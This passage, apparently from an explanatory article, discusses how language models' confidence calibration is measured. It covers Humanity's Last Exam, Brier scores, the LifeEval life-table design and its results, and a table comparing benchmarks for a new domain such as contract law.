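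Improvements in calibration error over time are harder to interpret. When the exam first appeared, models typically had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. A model that always states 90% confidence would have an error of 82 points at 8% accuracy and 35 points at 55% accuracy. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from more correct answers, without any change in stated confidence.

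The exam is also a deliberately unfavourable sample, since it includes only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Most of the questions are public, so they may be in newer models' training data. Scale Labs keeps a private set to check for this but publishes no model results on it.

A proper score can be just as misleading on this exam. In Wang and colleagues' test of ten models, GPT-5 nano had the best Brier score, 0.332, against 0.485 for Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini was much more accurate. GPT-5 nano got most questions wrong, but its stated confidence averaged only 51%, which helped its score.

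### Making the same question harder

Even without knowing the training data, a tester can change a question's difficulty and see whether the model's confidence changes with it. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to do this. The tester gives a model a person's sex and current age, and the model predicts the person's age at death and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables give the true probability for every prediction, so the tester can calculate the expected Brier score without sampling error from individual deaths.

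On the one-year questions, the 11 models stated an average confidence of 34%, but the true probability averaged 10%. A slope measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence did not fall. The slope averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six other chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so the model's confidence of about 80% barely changed whether its answer had to be right to within one year or twenty.

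LifeEval is useful because it works whether or not developers trained their models on life tables. If a model's confidence doesn't respond to an obvious change in difficulty on a familiar subject, it is unlikely to fall when the questions move from school science to contract law, which is harder for the model. A good result is less informative, because the width of the permitted range indicates difficulty much more clearly than anything in a legal question. The published results cover models from 2025 or earlier and report calibration as ECE, though the design would suit either the Brier score or the log score.

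### Choosing a test for a new domain

The substitutes exclude different explanations for a good score.

| Test | Main metric | Proper? | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench | Brier score | Yes | Whether developers trained on similar questions |
| ForecastBench | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | Yes, before adjustment | Whether the skill extends beyond familiar types of question |
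| FutureEval | Difference in log scores | Yes | How a chat model does without a forecasting system around it |
| Humanity's Last Exam | RMS calibration error | No | Whether confidence separates right from wrong answers |
| LifeEval | ECE | No | Whether the model recognises less obvious difficulty |

Nobody outside the company that tuned a commercial model can measure how much its calibration deteriorates outside the tuning domain, because they don't know which score to use as the in-domain baseline. Someone who wants to use the model for contract law only needs to know how well its confidence matches its accuracy on contract-law questions. The best available test is probably a private set of these questions, sorted by difficulty in advance and scored separately at each level. With 200 questions, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would have a margin of error of about seven points,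 small enough to detect the 30-point gap in the contract-law example. The result would apply only to the version of the model tested.
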